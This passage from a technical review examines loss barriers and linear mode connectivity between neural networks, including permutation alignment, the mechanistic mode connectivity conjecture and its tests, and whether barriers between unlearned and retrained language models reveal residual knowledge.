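How well weight matching worked depended heavily on network width. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s of standard width still had a barrier after matching, but it shrank to zero as the networks got wider. Kiss and colleagues point out that this first demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times the usual width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67% compared with leaving the neurons in their original order, but a substantial barrier remained. A remaining barrier could mean that no good ordering exists or that the algorithm missed one. *Git Re-Basin* acknowledges that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for a network of realistic width, because nobody can check all the orderings.

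The zero-barrier result also depended on a change to the architecture. Singh and Jaggi had earlier used a more flexible matching method on standard ResNet-18s and still found a barrier of 16 percentage points. Jordan and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the normalisation layers. The ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation, which rescales signals for each input even after training and so limits the loss of variance in mixed networks. With layer normalisation, the midpoint between two ResNet-20s at eight times the standard width scored 90.3% before any correction, compared with 32.3% for the batch-normalised pair described earlier.

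Correcting the activation statistics removed most of the discrepancy and reduced the barrier between standard ResNet-18s to 1.5 points. Jordan and colleagues also showed that the rise with depth was largely due to variance. In VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the correction but stayed small and roughly level after it. On ImageNet, the correction raised the accuracy of the midpoint between two aligned ResNet-50s from under 1% to 56.5%, but a barrier of about 20 points remained. Doubling the width reduced it to about 13 points, which is still large for aligned and corrected networks trained on identical data.

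In *Git Re-Basin*, matching neurons failed to connect networks from early in training, and connectivity appeared only gradually, which suggested that training creates it. But *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that a single neuron ordering can connect the networks from two training runs at each corresponding point in training. Some of the early failure must therefore come from difficulty in finding the ordering. The 2024 paper also separates two claims that earlier papers had conflated. Finding an ordering for each pair of networks is easier than finding one ordering per network that connects a whole collection at once, and the stronger claim remains a conjecture for sufficiently wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* questions the emphasis on ordering and suggests that greater width may help connectivity more directly than by increasing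 the number of available permutations.

Permutation alignment also leaves other symmetries in place, such as the rescaling between layers in the earlier two-weight chain. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with first demonstrating linear mode connectivity for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by using a broader class of symmetries that includes permutations. If two transformers still show a barrier after alignment by permutation alone, the remaining symmetries may be the cause.

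The conjecture may not apply to unlearned models, because it covers only solutions that ordinary training finds, and a method that deliberately raises the forget loss is not ordinary training. The restriction matters because *Git Re-Basin* constructs a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. If a barrier between an unlearned and a retrained model remains after alignment, the cause may be that unlearning moved the weights somewhere ordinary training rarely reaches, rather than that the model kept knowledge of the forget set.

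### Networks trained on different data

All these barriers arose between networks trained on the same data. Experiments have also repeatedly found networks that are connected despite being trained on separate data, which matters just as much for the test. Frankle and colleagues cite an early example by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), who trained small networks from the same starting weights on non-overlapping parts of MNIST and found constant test error on the line between them.

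In a harder version, *Git Re-Basin* split the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images into two halves. One half had 80% of the images from the first fifty classes and 20% of those from the other fifty, and the second half had the reverse. It then trained a ResNet-20 on each half, aligned the two networks by weight matching, and mixed them. The best mixture had a lower loss on the combined test set than either network, but not a higher accuracy. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with batch normalisation and corrected statistics. Their best mixture, 30% of the way along the line, had a test loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 for the best one in *Git Re-Basin*, and many of their other mixtures also beat both endpoints.

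In unlearning terms, each of these networks was trained without any of the 25,000 images the other learned from. Linear connection evidently doesn't require two networks to learn from the same examples, so the absence of a loss barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained one can't establish that the forget set has lost its influence. However, both networks saw some images of all 100 classes, and the loss was measured on fresh images. Neither team reports how the mixtures did on the images that only one network had trained on, where memorised examples would show.

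In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the data. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on separate halves of a dataset, and arranged the batches so that both copies received the same sequence of labels and only the images differed. With batches of 32, all the deeper networks had barriers or large drops in accuracy between the two copies. Only networks with one hidden layer had drops of 5 percentage points or less.

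Taken alone, this looks like good news for the barrier test, since different data produced a barrier. But the halves were random samples of the same collection, with the same mix of labels, so neither copy missed out on any concept. And the barriers depended on the training settings. For ResNets on MNIST, they shrank as the batches got larger or the learning rate got smaller, and eventually disappeared, although the two copies still had no image in common. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an earlier formula for the scale of the noise in training,

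g = ε(N/B − 1),

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. For 30,000 images, going from batches of 32 to batches of 1,024 reduces g by a factor of about 33. They treat a difference in data as one more source of noise, which larger batches average out. Altıntaş and colleagues, by contrast, report that batch size made no significant difference to connectivity in their much simpler networks, so its effect probably depends on the architecture.

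One result supports the test. Hepburn and colleagues chose settings under which ResNets trained on balanced halves of a dataset, in different random orders, stayed connected. When they gave the halves the same kind of 80/20 label imbalance as in the merging experiment, a barrier appeared. Training randomness alone had produced no barrier under these settings, so this one reflected what the training sets contained. It is doubtful how far this result applies to unlearning, because MLPs (plain fully connected networks) and an 11-layer VGG network stayed connected under the same imbalance. The imbalance was also much larger than is typical in unlearning, where Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, removed 500 images out of 50,000.

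### Flat curves, dips and small rises

The barrier is a single number taken from a curve, and researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions from the curve's shape than it supports. In an influential early case, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) found that the loss fell steadily along the line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights, and concluded that the tasks were relatively easy to optimise. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested this kind of inference by changing the data, starting weights and optimiser, mostly for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and comparing the curves with the networks' test accuracy.

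Vlaar and Frankle found that a steady fall in loss along the straight line from initial to final weights did not consistently go with better accuracy. Pretraining gave a steady fall and better accuracy, but training on less data gave a steady fall and worse accuracy. Among three fixed learning rates, the middle one had the best accuracy and was the only one whose loss did not fall steadily. The distance between initial and final weights did not explain the barriers either, since the networks trained at the highest rate should have moved furthest, yet their loss fell steadily. In one experiment, they trained new networks from the weights at the top of a barrier. These networks ended up more accurate than the old ones, with no barrier between their initial and final weights.

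These experiments did not compare two independently trained networks, so their results have little bearing on the line from an unlearned model to a retrained one. They apply more closely to the line from the original model to the unlearned one, because that line also joins the start of a training process to its end. A hump in the loss along that line is weak evidence about how well the process worked.

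Loss curves can also hide a drop in accuracy. In a more recent study, Hepburn and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and found no barrier in test loss, yet the mixed networks were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. They attributed this to overfitting. An overfitted classifier is often confident when it is wrong, and cross-entropy loss is very high for confident errors. For example, a classifier that is right and certain on 60% of the test images but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001 on the rest has an average loss of 0.4 × 6.91 ≈ 2.76. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.30. Mixing weights could turn the first network into something like the second, which would lower the loss while accuracy fell to near chance.

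In a companion experiment, Hepburn and colleagues interpolated between networks trained from different random weights on the same data. On the training images, there was a clear loss barrier and accuracy fell by about 80 points. On the test images, loss looked flat along the same stretch of the line because it was already high at the endpoints. Test loss alone would therefore have made the networks seem connected. This is a strong reason for unlearning studies to plot results on the retain set, which both networks trained on, and to plot accuracy alongside loss.

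Some of their other loss curves dipped below both endpoints, with a hump between the dips where accuracy fell. A barrier measured from the endpoints can miss this hump entirely, so they measured it from the dips, which adds a fourth reference level to the three already used. In another mismatch, networks trained on different spectral bands of satellite images had loss barriers that were small or close to zero, while average precision, the accuracy measure for that task, dropped by up to 15%.

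Accuracy can also rise along the line for reasons unrelated to anything forgotten. The small gains that Kiss and colleagues documented near the endpoints depend on the networks being aligned. Across 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without alignment, the same move lowered it by 0.07 points. To test whether any change of the same size would raise accuracy, Kiss and colleagues reversed the direction of movement for a random half of the weights, so that every weight still moved as far as before. The gain vanished, so it depends on moving towards another trained network whose neurons are in a compatible order.

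The effect was larger in damaged networks. When Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain near the endpoints grew to about 1.5 points. Unlearning can also damage a network, so mixing a little of a retrained model into an unlearned one may make it slightly better at the forgotten images, and this need not mean that suppressed knowledge is coming back. The networks in this experiment had not been through unlearning, and their accuracy on fresh images rose in the same way.

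## Experiments on networks that rely on different cues

Training randomness and neuron order can create a loss barrier between networks that have learned the same thing. If a barrier remains after the neurons are aligned, the two networks may make their predictions in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) proposed this link, and Cheng and Amiri depend on it when they conclude that most approximate unlearning works through different mechanisms from retraining. The evidence for the link comes from networks that rely on different cues in images or text, and none of those networks had been through unlearning.

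### What counts as a mechanism

One classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them. Both do well on ordinary photographs, but replacing the grass with sand harms only the classifier that uses the background. Lubana and colleagues build their definition on this kind of test. They assume that independent hidden variables z₁ to zₘ generate each image, perhaps one for the shape and another for the background. An intervention Aᵢ sets zᵢ to a new value α and leaves the other variables alone. A network with weights w is invariant to Aᵢ if the intervention does not change its loss on average:

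average over α of L(w, data with zᵢ set to α) = L(w, original data).

Two networks with weights w₁ and w₂ are mechanistically similar when they are invariant to the same set of interventions, I(w₁) = I(w₂), and mechanistically dissimilar otherwise.

This definition of a mechanism depends on a network's behaviour, specifically which changes to the input raise its loss, and not on how the network computes its answer. The definition is also binary. A network that loses 5 points of accuracy when the grass is removed and one that loses 80 both lack invariance to the background, so they count as similar if their other invariances match.

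The conjecture is that two networks with low loss on the same dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line without a loss barrier can join them, even after allowing for architectural symmetries such as neuron order. The converse, which is logically independent of the conjecture, is that dissimilar networks always have a barrier between them, or equivalently that networks without a barrier share a mechanism.

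### The proof for a small network

Lubana and colleagues support the conjecture with a theorem about networks that, like the earlier |x| example, average the outputs of one layer of ReLU units. If two such networks and every mixture of their weights fit the data perfectly, each neuron must be active on the same examples in both networks. As the weights move along the line between the networks, a neuron that switches on or off bends the output upwards. Upward bends from different neurons can't cancel, so an output that is correct at both ends would be too low in between. In the |x| example, the output fell to zero at the midpoint.

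The theorem then compares a simple cue with a complex one. A single threshold separates the classes along the simple cue, but the classes alternate in bands along the complex cue, so separating them takes several thresholds. Lubana and colleagues argue that neurons that use the simple cue must be active on different examples from neurons that use the complex one, and that reordering the neurons can't remove this difference. Networks that rely on cues of different complexity therefore can't be linearly connected.

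They present this as verifying the conjecture in a simplified setting, but the theorem shows that dissimilar mechanisms imply a barrier, which is a restricted form of the converse. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same mechanism can always be aligned and connected, and they have only experimental evidence for that. In one experiment, they trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples. Two networks that had learned the complex cue from different random seeds could be connected after alignment, but neither could be connected to a network that used the simple cue.

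A network trained on data with both cues learned to use only the simple one. It was linearly connected to a network trained with the simple cue alone, so including the complex cue in the training data did not affect the barrier.

### Images with an added cue

For more realistic tests, Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, they drew a 3×3-pixel box whose position depended on the correct label. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the label's number and its position gave the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from the corresponding class. Networks tend to learn such easy cues before they learn about the objects.

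They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks with the cue on a chosen share of the images, and others without the cue. They then tested each network on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a randomised cue, and with the original cue on a randomly chosen image. Randomising the cue did not affect the accuracy of the networks trained without it, but sharply reduced the accuracy of those trained with it.

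Accuracy fell along the straight line between a network trained with the cue and one trained without it, even after activation matching. A curved path did connect them:

(1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)w₁₂ + t²w₂.

Here w₁₂ is a bend point that must be trained to keep loss low along the curve. A curve that kept loss low on one version of the images generally failed to do so on others, because the networks along it relied on the cue to different degrees.

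The straight-line result is weak evidence that the cue caused the barrier, because each network started from its own random weights. Networks that start from different weights can keep a sizeable barrier after alignment even when trained on identical data, as the earlier ResNet-18s did. Correcting the activation statistics removed most of the ResNet-18s' barrier, but Lubana and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe their alignment.

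### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of separate starting points. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained with the cue, fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it, and measured the loss along the straight line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the cue.

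The conjecture predicts this pattern, but the learning rate could explain both changes. A high rate can create a barrier by itself, and it also gives the network more opportunity to replace what it has learned. A useful control would be to fine-tune at the same rate on images that still have the cue. If a barrier appeared while the network still used the cue in the same way, the barrier would not be evidence of a new mechanism.

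When the cue had predicted the label perfectly in the original training data, fine-tuning produced a barrier even at a small learning rate, which counts against an explanation based on learning rate alone. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the objects, so they had to learn a new way to classify them.

In another experiment, ResNet-18s were trained on 47,500 images, and only 2,500 cue-free images were available for fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, where 60% of the original training images had the cue. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the cue, so a network that ignores the cue should score about 10%.

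| Training on the 2,500 cue-free images | No cue | Cue present | Cue randomised | Picture randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| The same without its barrier term | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
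| Training from random weights | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks classified images without the cue reasonably well, but they followed the cue whenever it was present. Measuring accuracy only on cue-free images would not have revealed this. A network trained from random weights ignored the cue, but with so few training images, its accuracy was below 50%.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

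Lubana and colleagues designed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to remove a network's reliance on a cue. It fine-tunes the network while deliberately creating a barrier between the new weights w and the original weights w_C. The method needs a large set of images with the cue and a small set without it, and it has three parts.

1. Lower the ordinary classification loss on the cue-free images.
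2. Choose a random t between 0 and 1, build the mixed network (1 − t)w + t·w_C, and measure its loss on images with the cue. Adjust w to bring that loss towards 1.
3. For each class, compute the network's average internal representation of images with the cue and of images without it, taken just before the output layer. Adjust w to bring the two averages together.

As a formula, the total is

loss on cue-free images + average over t of |1 − loss of the mixed network on cue images| + (1/K) × sum over classes of (distance between the two averages)²,

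where K is the number of classes. The barrier term has a target of 1 because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and without a target the optimiser could go on raising it indefinitely. Only w changes, so the gradient from the mixed network is multiplied by 1 − t. In practice, CBFT alternates between the barrier and representation terms.

On CIFAR-10, CBFT almost eliminated reliance on the cue and lowered accuracy on cue-free images by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-100, when 90% of the original training images had the cue, accuracy after CBFT was 72.9% with the cue and 28.5% without it. Lubana and colleagues' description of the resulting networks as completely invariant to cues is therefore too strong for CIFAR-100.

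The barrier term's contribution also varied. On CIFAR-10, the method without it still reduced accuracy on randomised images to 24.4%, compared with 83.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The term was essential on CIFAR-100 with the cue on 60% of the original images, where leaving it out raised accuracy on randomised images from 14.6% to 81.6%.

The success of CBFT is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks. CBFT creates the barrier directly and reliance on the cue then falls, but the barrier term also penalises that reliance directly, so the result doesn't show that a barrier alone would have the same effect. The term draws t from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so values near 0 are about 60% as likely as values near 0.5. When t is near 0, the mixed network is almost the new network itself, and the factor 1 − t gives those draws the most influence. A network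 that follows the cue has a very low loss on images with the cue, so pushing that loss towards 1 penalises the new network for following it.

A network separated from the original by a loss barrier may also have changed in an unwanted way. On Dominoes, with the cue on 70% of the original images, Lubana and colleagues tried CBFT without the representation term. Accuracy was 74.6% without the clothing picture but 28.2% with it. They suggest that the network had become anti-correlated with the cue and used it to give wrong answers. But a randomly chosen clothing picture reduced accuracy about as much, to 24.9%, so any second picture seems to have disrupted the network, whether or not it matched the class. Either way, the network had moved away from the original without learning to ignore the added picture. Siddiqui and colleagues later used CBFT for unlearning, where a similar failure would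 leave a network that does unusually badly on the forget set.

### Text classifiers that differ only in their random seed

In the image experiments, the researchers decided in advance which cue a network would learn. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looks instead for differences that arise by chance among copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the order of the examples and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of the final layer.

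The main task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can often get the right answer by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. This shortcut fails on a pair such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". HANS, a test set, contains many such pairs. Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on HANS's word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Linear paths between models in the same group had little or no barrier on ordinary MNLI examples, while paths between the groups tended to have one. Sharing a pretrained model therefore does not guarantee linear connectivity, although Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barrier between fine-tuned image classifiers.

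#### Grouping the models by their barriers

Juneja and colleagues divided the models into two clusters based on the "convexity gap", which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. If the loss starts and ends at 0.40, dips to 0.30 in two places and rises to 0.38 between them, the usual barrier is zero but the convexity gap is 0.08. They measured the loss on 512 examples at steps of one tenth along each line.

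The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% in the larger cluster. Both averages were below the 50% expected from random guessing. On ordinary MNLI examples, the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%, respectively. Models in the larger cluster also tended to rely on another shortcut, accepting any hypothesis that is a complete phrase or clause of the first sentence. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster used sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words.

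The link was weaker on the other tasks. For models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the average score on a challenge set with scrambled word order was 0.436 in one cluster and 0.424 in the other. The clusters corresponded more closely to performance on ordinary questions. In a task on grammatical sentences, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps. It did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

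A more serious difficulty is that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without forming clear clusters. Distance in weight space also predicted the BERT models' behaviour on the challenge sets very well, so it is unclear how much the barriers added. Neuron order probably does not explain the clusters, since an alignment algorithm run within each attention head found nothing to reorder.

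These clusters are the best evidence that a barrier can accompany a real difference in how networks generalise. They also create a problem for using barriers to test unlearning, because all the models for a given task were trained on the same data. Two retrained models could also learn different strategies by chance and have a barrier between them, although neither had trained on the forget set. So even if every barrier indicated a different mechanism, a barrier would not show that the unlearned model had retained information about the forget set.

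### When there is no barrier

Cheng and Amiri also use the converse. They cite Lubana and colleagues for the claim that linearly connected networks share internal mechanisms, and infer that the one unlearning method with smooth lines to retraining works in a similar way to it. Simple linear models show that the converse is false in general. Suppose each example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always equal the correct answer y. One model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. Every mixture outputs

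(1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂ = y,

so the loss is zero along the whole line. Randomising x₁ ruins the first model's predictions and leaves the other's unchanged, so the models are mechanistically dissimilar by definition. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases. They consider them unlikely in practice because gradient training tends to learn all equally simple cues together, but this argument covers only some kinds of networks and cues.

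Even networks joined by a low-loss curve compute different functions and make different predictions on test examples, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* emphasises. For one unlearning method, applied to a language model trained on news articles, Cheng and Amiri found that measures of forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed along a connecting curve, while a privacy-leakage score ranged from about −100 to +100.

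More recent papers tend to restate the conjecture rather than test it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats it as established that networks without a linear connection rely on different cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls this a conjecture.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) suggests one way to test the converse. Sun and Troitskii split the weight changes made by fine-tuning into components and removed the smallest. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced a measure of reliance on shortcuts by up to a factor of five while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. If there were no loss barrier on the line between the trimmed and untrimmed models, they would be linearly connected despite differing substantially in their reliance on shortcuts.

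### From a known cue to forgotten examples

In the image experiments, researchers could randomise the cue to test directly whether a network used it, and could check the barrier against that result. In unlearning, there is usually no single visible feature to randomise, so researchers would have to detect the difference from the barrier without that check.

Residual knowledge may also fall outside the definition of a mechanism. In the earlier two-factor example, the unlearned and retrained models gave the same output on every input, but the unlearned model would relearn the forgotten example much faster. So the two models respond identically to every intervention and are mechanistically similar. A theory that links barriers to differences in invariance makes no prediction about this kind of hidden knowledge.

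Even when residual knowledge affects the outputs, the difference can be tiny. Suppose an unlearned network still classifies all 500 atypical aeroplanes in a forget set correctly and a retrained one gets half of them right. They differ on 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.5%. By contrast, randomising the box in the cue experiment changed the accuracy of an ordinarily fine-tuned network by about 75 points. Measuring loss on the forget set alone would make the smaller difference easier to detect, but the conjecture assumes that both networks have low loss on the dataset used, which is often false for atypical forgotten images.

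The conjecture also requires that no symmetry of the architecture could remove the barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists changes besides neuron reordering that preserve a network's function, including certain rotations of its weights. Lubana and colleagues set most of these aside because ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks that differ only in such ways. An unlearning procedure that moves the weights to an unusual region might produce such networks. A barrier measured without any alignment does not meet the conjecture's conditions.

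## Direct comparisons of unlearned and retrained models

Cheng and Amiri appear to have published the only study that interpolates linearly between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Their first version, from April 2025, compares unlearned models only with each other, so all their results on retraining come from the much revised version of July 2026. They call their framework "mode connectivity in unlearning" (MCU). *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (Shi and Wang, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for an unlearning method that searches a curved path from the original model for networks that forget better.

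### Two conditions and two barrier scores

For two unlearned models to be connected, the path between them has to meet the two conditions described earlier, with the sign reversed on the forget set. If Lᵣ(t) is the retain loss and L_f(t) the forget loss at position t, then for every t

Lᵣ(t) ≤ (1 − t)Lᵣ(0) + tLᵣ(1)

L_f(t) ≥ (1 − t)L_f(0) + tL_f(1).

One classification test shows why both conditions are needed. Accuracy on the forget set hardly changed along the line between two unlearned models, but accuracy on the retain set dropped sharply in the middle, so Cheng and Amiri did not count the models as connected.

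Although the definition uses loss, most of their curves show benchmark scores. Their maximum barrier is the one measured above the worse endpoint. For a score f that is worse when it is higher, such as how closely a model reproduces a forgotten text, the mean barrier is

mean barrier = ∫₀¹ max{f(t) − max{f(0), f(1)}, 0} dt.

They average the maximum and mean barriers over the forget-set scores, using 16 models per path, and leave out the retain-set scores because these barely change in most cases. Suppose a text-overlap score is 20 at one end of the path and 30 at the other, and rises to 48 in between. The maximum barrier is 48 − 30 = 18. If the part above 30 is a triangle covering half the path, the mean barrier is ½ × 18 × ½ = 4.5. Scores for which higher is better have to be reversed for either barrier to make sense.

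### Benchmarks and unlearning methods

The language-model experiments use three benchmarks. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE uses news articles and books and tests separately whether a model can still recite the forgotten text and whether it can answer questions about it. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

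The three classification datasets are CIFAR-10; DDI2013, a collection of medical sentences about drug interactions; and NLVR2, where the task is to determine whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Their forget sets range from 2% to 10% of the data.

| Method | What it does to the original model |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the forget loss and does nothing to protect the retain set |
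| GradDiff | Raises the forget loss while lowering the retain loss |
| Random labelling | Trains on the forget set with wrong labels, alongside correctly labelled retain data |
| SalUn | Applies random labelling only to the weights that matter most for the forget set |
| Bad Teaching | Trains the model to imitate the original on retain data and an untrained network on forget data |
| NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Makes the forgotten answers less likely, with a push that weakens as they become improbable |
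| SimNPO | A later variant of NPO |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representations of forget data |

NPO is the one method that turned out to be smoothly connected to retraining, so its difference from gradient ascent matters. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forgotten answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO takes the gradient-ascent step for that answer and multiplies it by

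2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where β is a setting, often 0.1. The factor starts at 1. By the time the answer is ten billion times less likely, it has fallen to 0.18. That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or parts of words). A 30-token answer reaches it when each token is slightly less than half as likely as before. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

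### The line to the retrained model

Cheng and Amiri found that, on forgetting scores, only NPO produced a model with a smooth connection to the retrained one. Scores for abilities the model was meant to keep stayed fairly stable along the line between the unlearned and retrained models for every method except gradient ascent. They conclude that most approximate unlearning reaches a working model through different mechanisms from retraining, and that a model's continued usefulness is weak evidence that it works like a retrained one.

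The evidence that NPO stood apart from the other methods is a set of curves for TOFU. Neither the text nor the captions give a barrier size for any pair of unlearned and retrained models, so the difference isn't quantified. The caption for the curves refers to further results in the appendix, but the captions there describe comparisons between unlearning methods.

Cheng and Amiri stress that the endpoints often had comparable utility, meaning performance on what the model should keep. The endpoints can still differ a great deal on the forget set, and one of TOFU's main scores can turn that difference into an abrupt drop. This score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a per-question score in the tested model with the distribution in the retrained model. If D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and n is the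 number of questions, then approximately

p = 2(e^(−nD²) − e^(−4nD²) + e^(−9nD²) − …).

Forget quality is at or near 1 by construction at the retrained end of the line, and at the other end it depends on how well the unlearned model matches the retrained one. Suppose D grows linearly from 0 to 0.20 along the line. TOFU's 1% forget set has 40 questions and its 10% set has 400.

| t | D | Forget quality with 40 questions | Forget quality with 400 questions |
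|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (retrained) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.0002 |
| 1 (unlearned) | 0.20 | 0.40 | below 0.000001 |

With 400 questions, forget quality collapses between t = 0.25 and t = 0.5, although the distributions change steadily. The curve never gets worse than its worse endpoint, so both barrier scores are zero, but it would hardly look smooth on a plot. If a method's unlearned model already matched the retrained one on the forget set, its curve would be flat. NPO's smooth curve could therefore partly reflect a good match at the endpoint. That would count in NPO's favour, but it can be measured without interpolation. Scores based on word overlap don't collapse suddenly when the distributions change steadily, so an abrupt change in those scores would be harder to dismiss.

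If a mixture on this line reproduced facts about the invented authors in the forget set much better than either endpoint, that would be strong evidence of residual knowledge. The retrained model has never seen those authors, so the facts could only have come from the unlearned model's weights. The maximum barrier, applied to a text-overlap score, measures this kind of rise. The rise would have to be large, because mixing can also repair some damage from unlearning and make the answers more fluent, which raises the overlap a little. An ordinary loss barrier, where the mixtures get worse at everything, is not evidence of this kind.

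### What "retrained" means for a language model

Cheng and Amiri describe the reference model as "retrained from scratch" but do not name its starting weights. For a small image classifier, this phrase usually means starting from random weights, but it almost certainly cannot mean that on TOFU, because 4,000 questions and answers are far too few to teach a network English. Usually on this benchmark, the original model is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on all 200 fictional authors, and the retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the authors in the retain set. This reference is still fair, because pretraining cannot have taught the model anything about fictional authors.

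MUSE makes its reference model the same way. WMDP has no reference model because the hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, and repeating pretraining without that knowledge would be too expensive.

The result for NPO also suggests that both models started from the same pretrained model. Networks trained from separate random weights usually have large barriers between them unless someone first aligns their neurons, so a linear path without a barrier between two such language models would be very surprising.

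Shared pretraining changes what a barrier can mean. Let w₀ be the pretrained weights, a the change from fine-tuning on all the data, b the change from fine-tuning on the retain set, and u the change made by unlearning. The difference between the unlearned and retrained models is

(w₀ + a + u) − (w₀ + b) = (a − b) + u.

The pretrained weights cancel. The term a − b is the difference between two fine-tuning runs that share at least 90% of their data, and it combines the influence of the forget set with training randomness. The term u is the change the unlearning method made to the weights. If the method barely changes them, u is close to zero and the two models are effectively fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, which Neyshabur and colleagues found to be connected in their image experiments. If the method moves the weights a long way, u dominates the difference, and a barrier becomes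 more likely as the distance grows.

A barrier in this setup could therefore indicate too much unlearning rather than too little. This may also be why NPO stood out. The gradient of its forgetting loss shrinks as the forgotten answers become improbable, so NPO may have stayed closer to the original model and therefore to the retrained one. This explanation is a guess until someone compares the distances between the models, but it doesn't require NPO and retraining to share a mechanism.

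#### No comparison between retrained models

Cheng and Amiri do not report a baseline comparing two retrained models. Two models fine-tuned on TOFU's retain set with different random seeds might also lack a smooth connection. Some of the BERT classifiers in Juneja and colleagues' study lacked one, even though they shared their pretraining and training data. Without the baseline, we cannot tell how unusual the rough curves for most unlearning methods are.

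The NPO result partly makes up for this. The retrained model was connected to the NPO model, so training randomness had not cut it off from every other model. The difference between NPO and the other methods is therefore probably due to the methods themselves, but the cause could be the size of the weight change, how well the models match on the forget set, damage to the model, or the unlearning mechanism. A second retrained model might also have been connected to a different set of methods.

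### From the original model to the unlearned one

Cheng and Amiri also plot scores along the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. The interpolated models behaved much like the original for a large part of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only in particular regions.

Scores for no longer reproducing the forgotten text also improved earlier than broader measures of forgetting. Cheng and Amiri summarise this as "suppress first, unlearn later", meaning that a model first stops repeating the text while keeping much of the underlying knowledge, and loses more of that knowledge later.

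On TOFU, some of this pattern could arise because forget quality is a p-value. Read from the bottom up, the table above shows a model whose distributions steadily approach those of the retrained one. With 400 questions, forget quality stays close to zero for half the line and then jumps. Word overlap could fall steadily over the same stretch, so it would seem to improve first. The p-value cannot explain the similar order on MUSE, where recitation fades before question answering, because both of those scores measure text overlap.

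The mixtures on this line are also not stages that the model passed through during unlearning. Gradient steps can follow a curved route, so abilities may fade along the straight line in a different order from the one in which the method removed them.

### Barriers between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri report barrier sizes only for paths between unlearned models. The table shows how these barriers change with the size of the forget set and the size of the language model (in billions of parameters).

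| Model | Maximum, 1% forget set | Maximum, 5% | Maximum, 10% | Mean, 1% forget set | Mean, 5% | Mean, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
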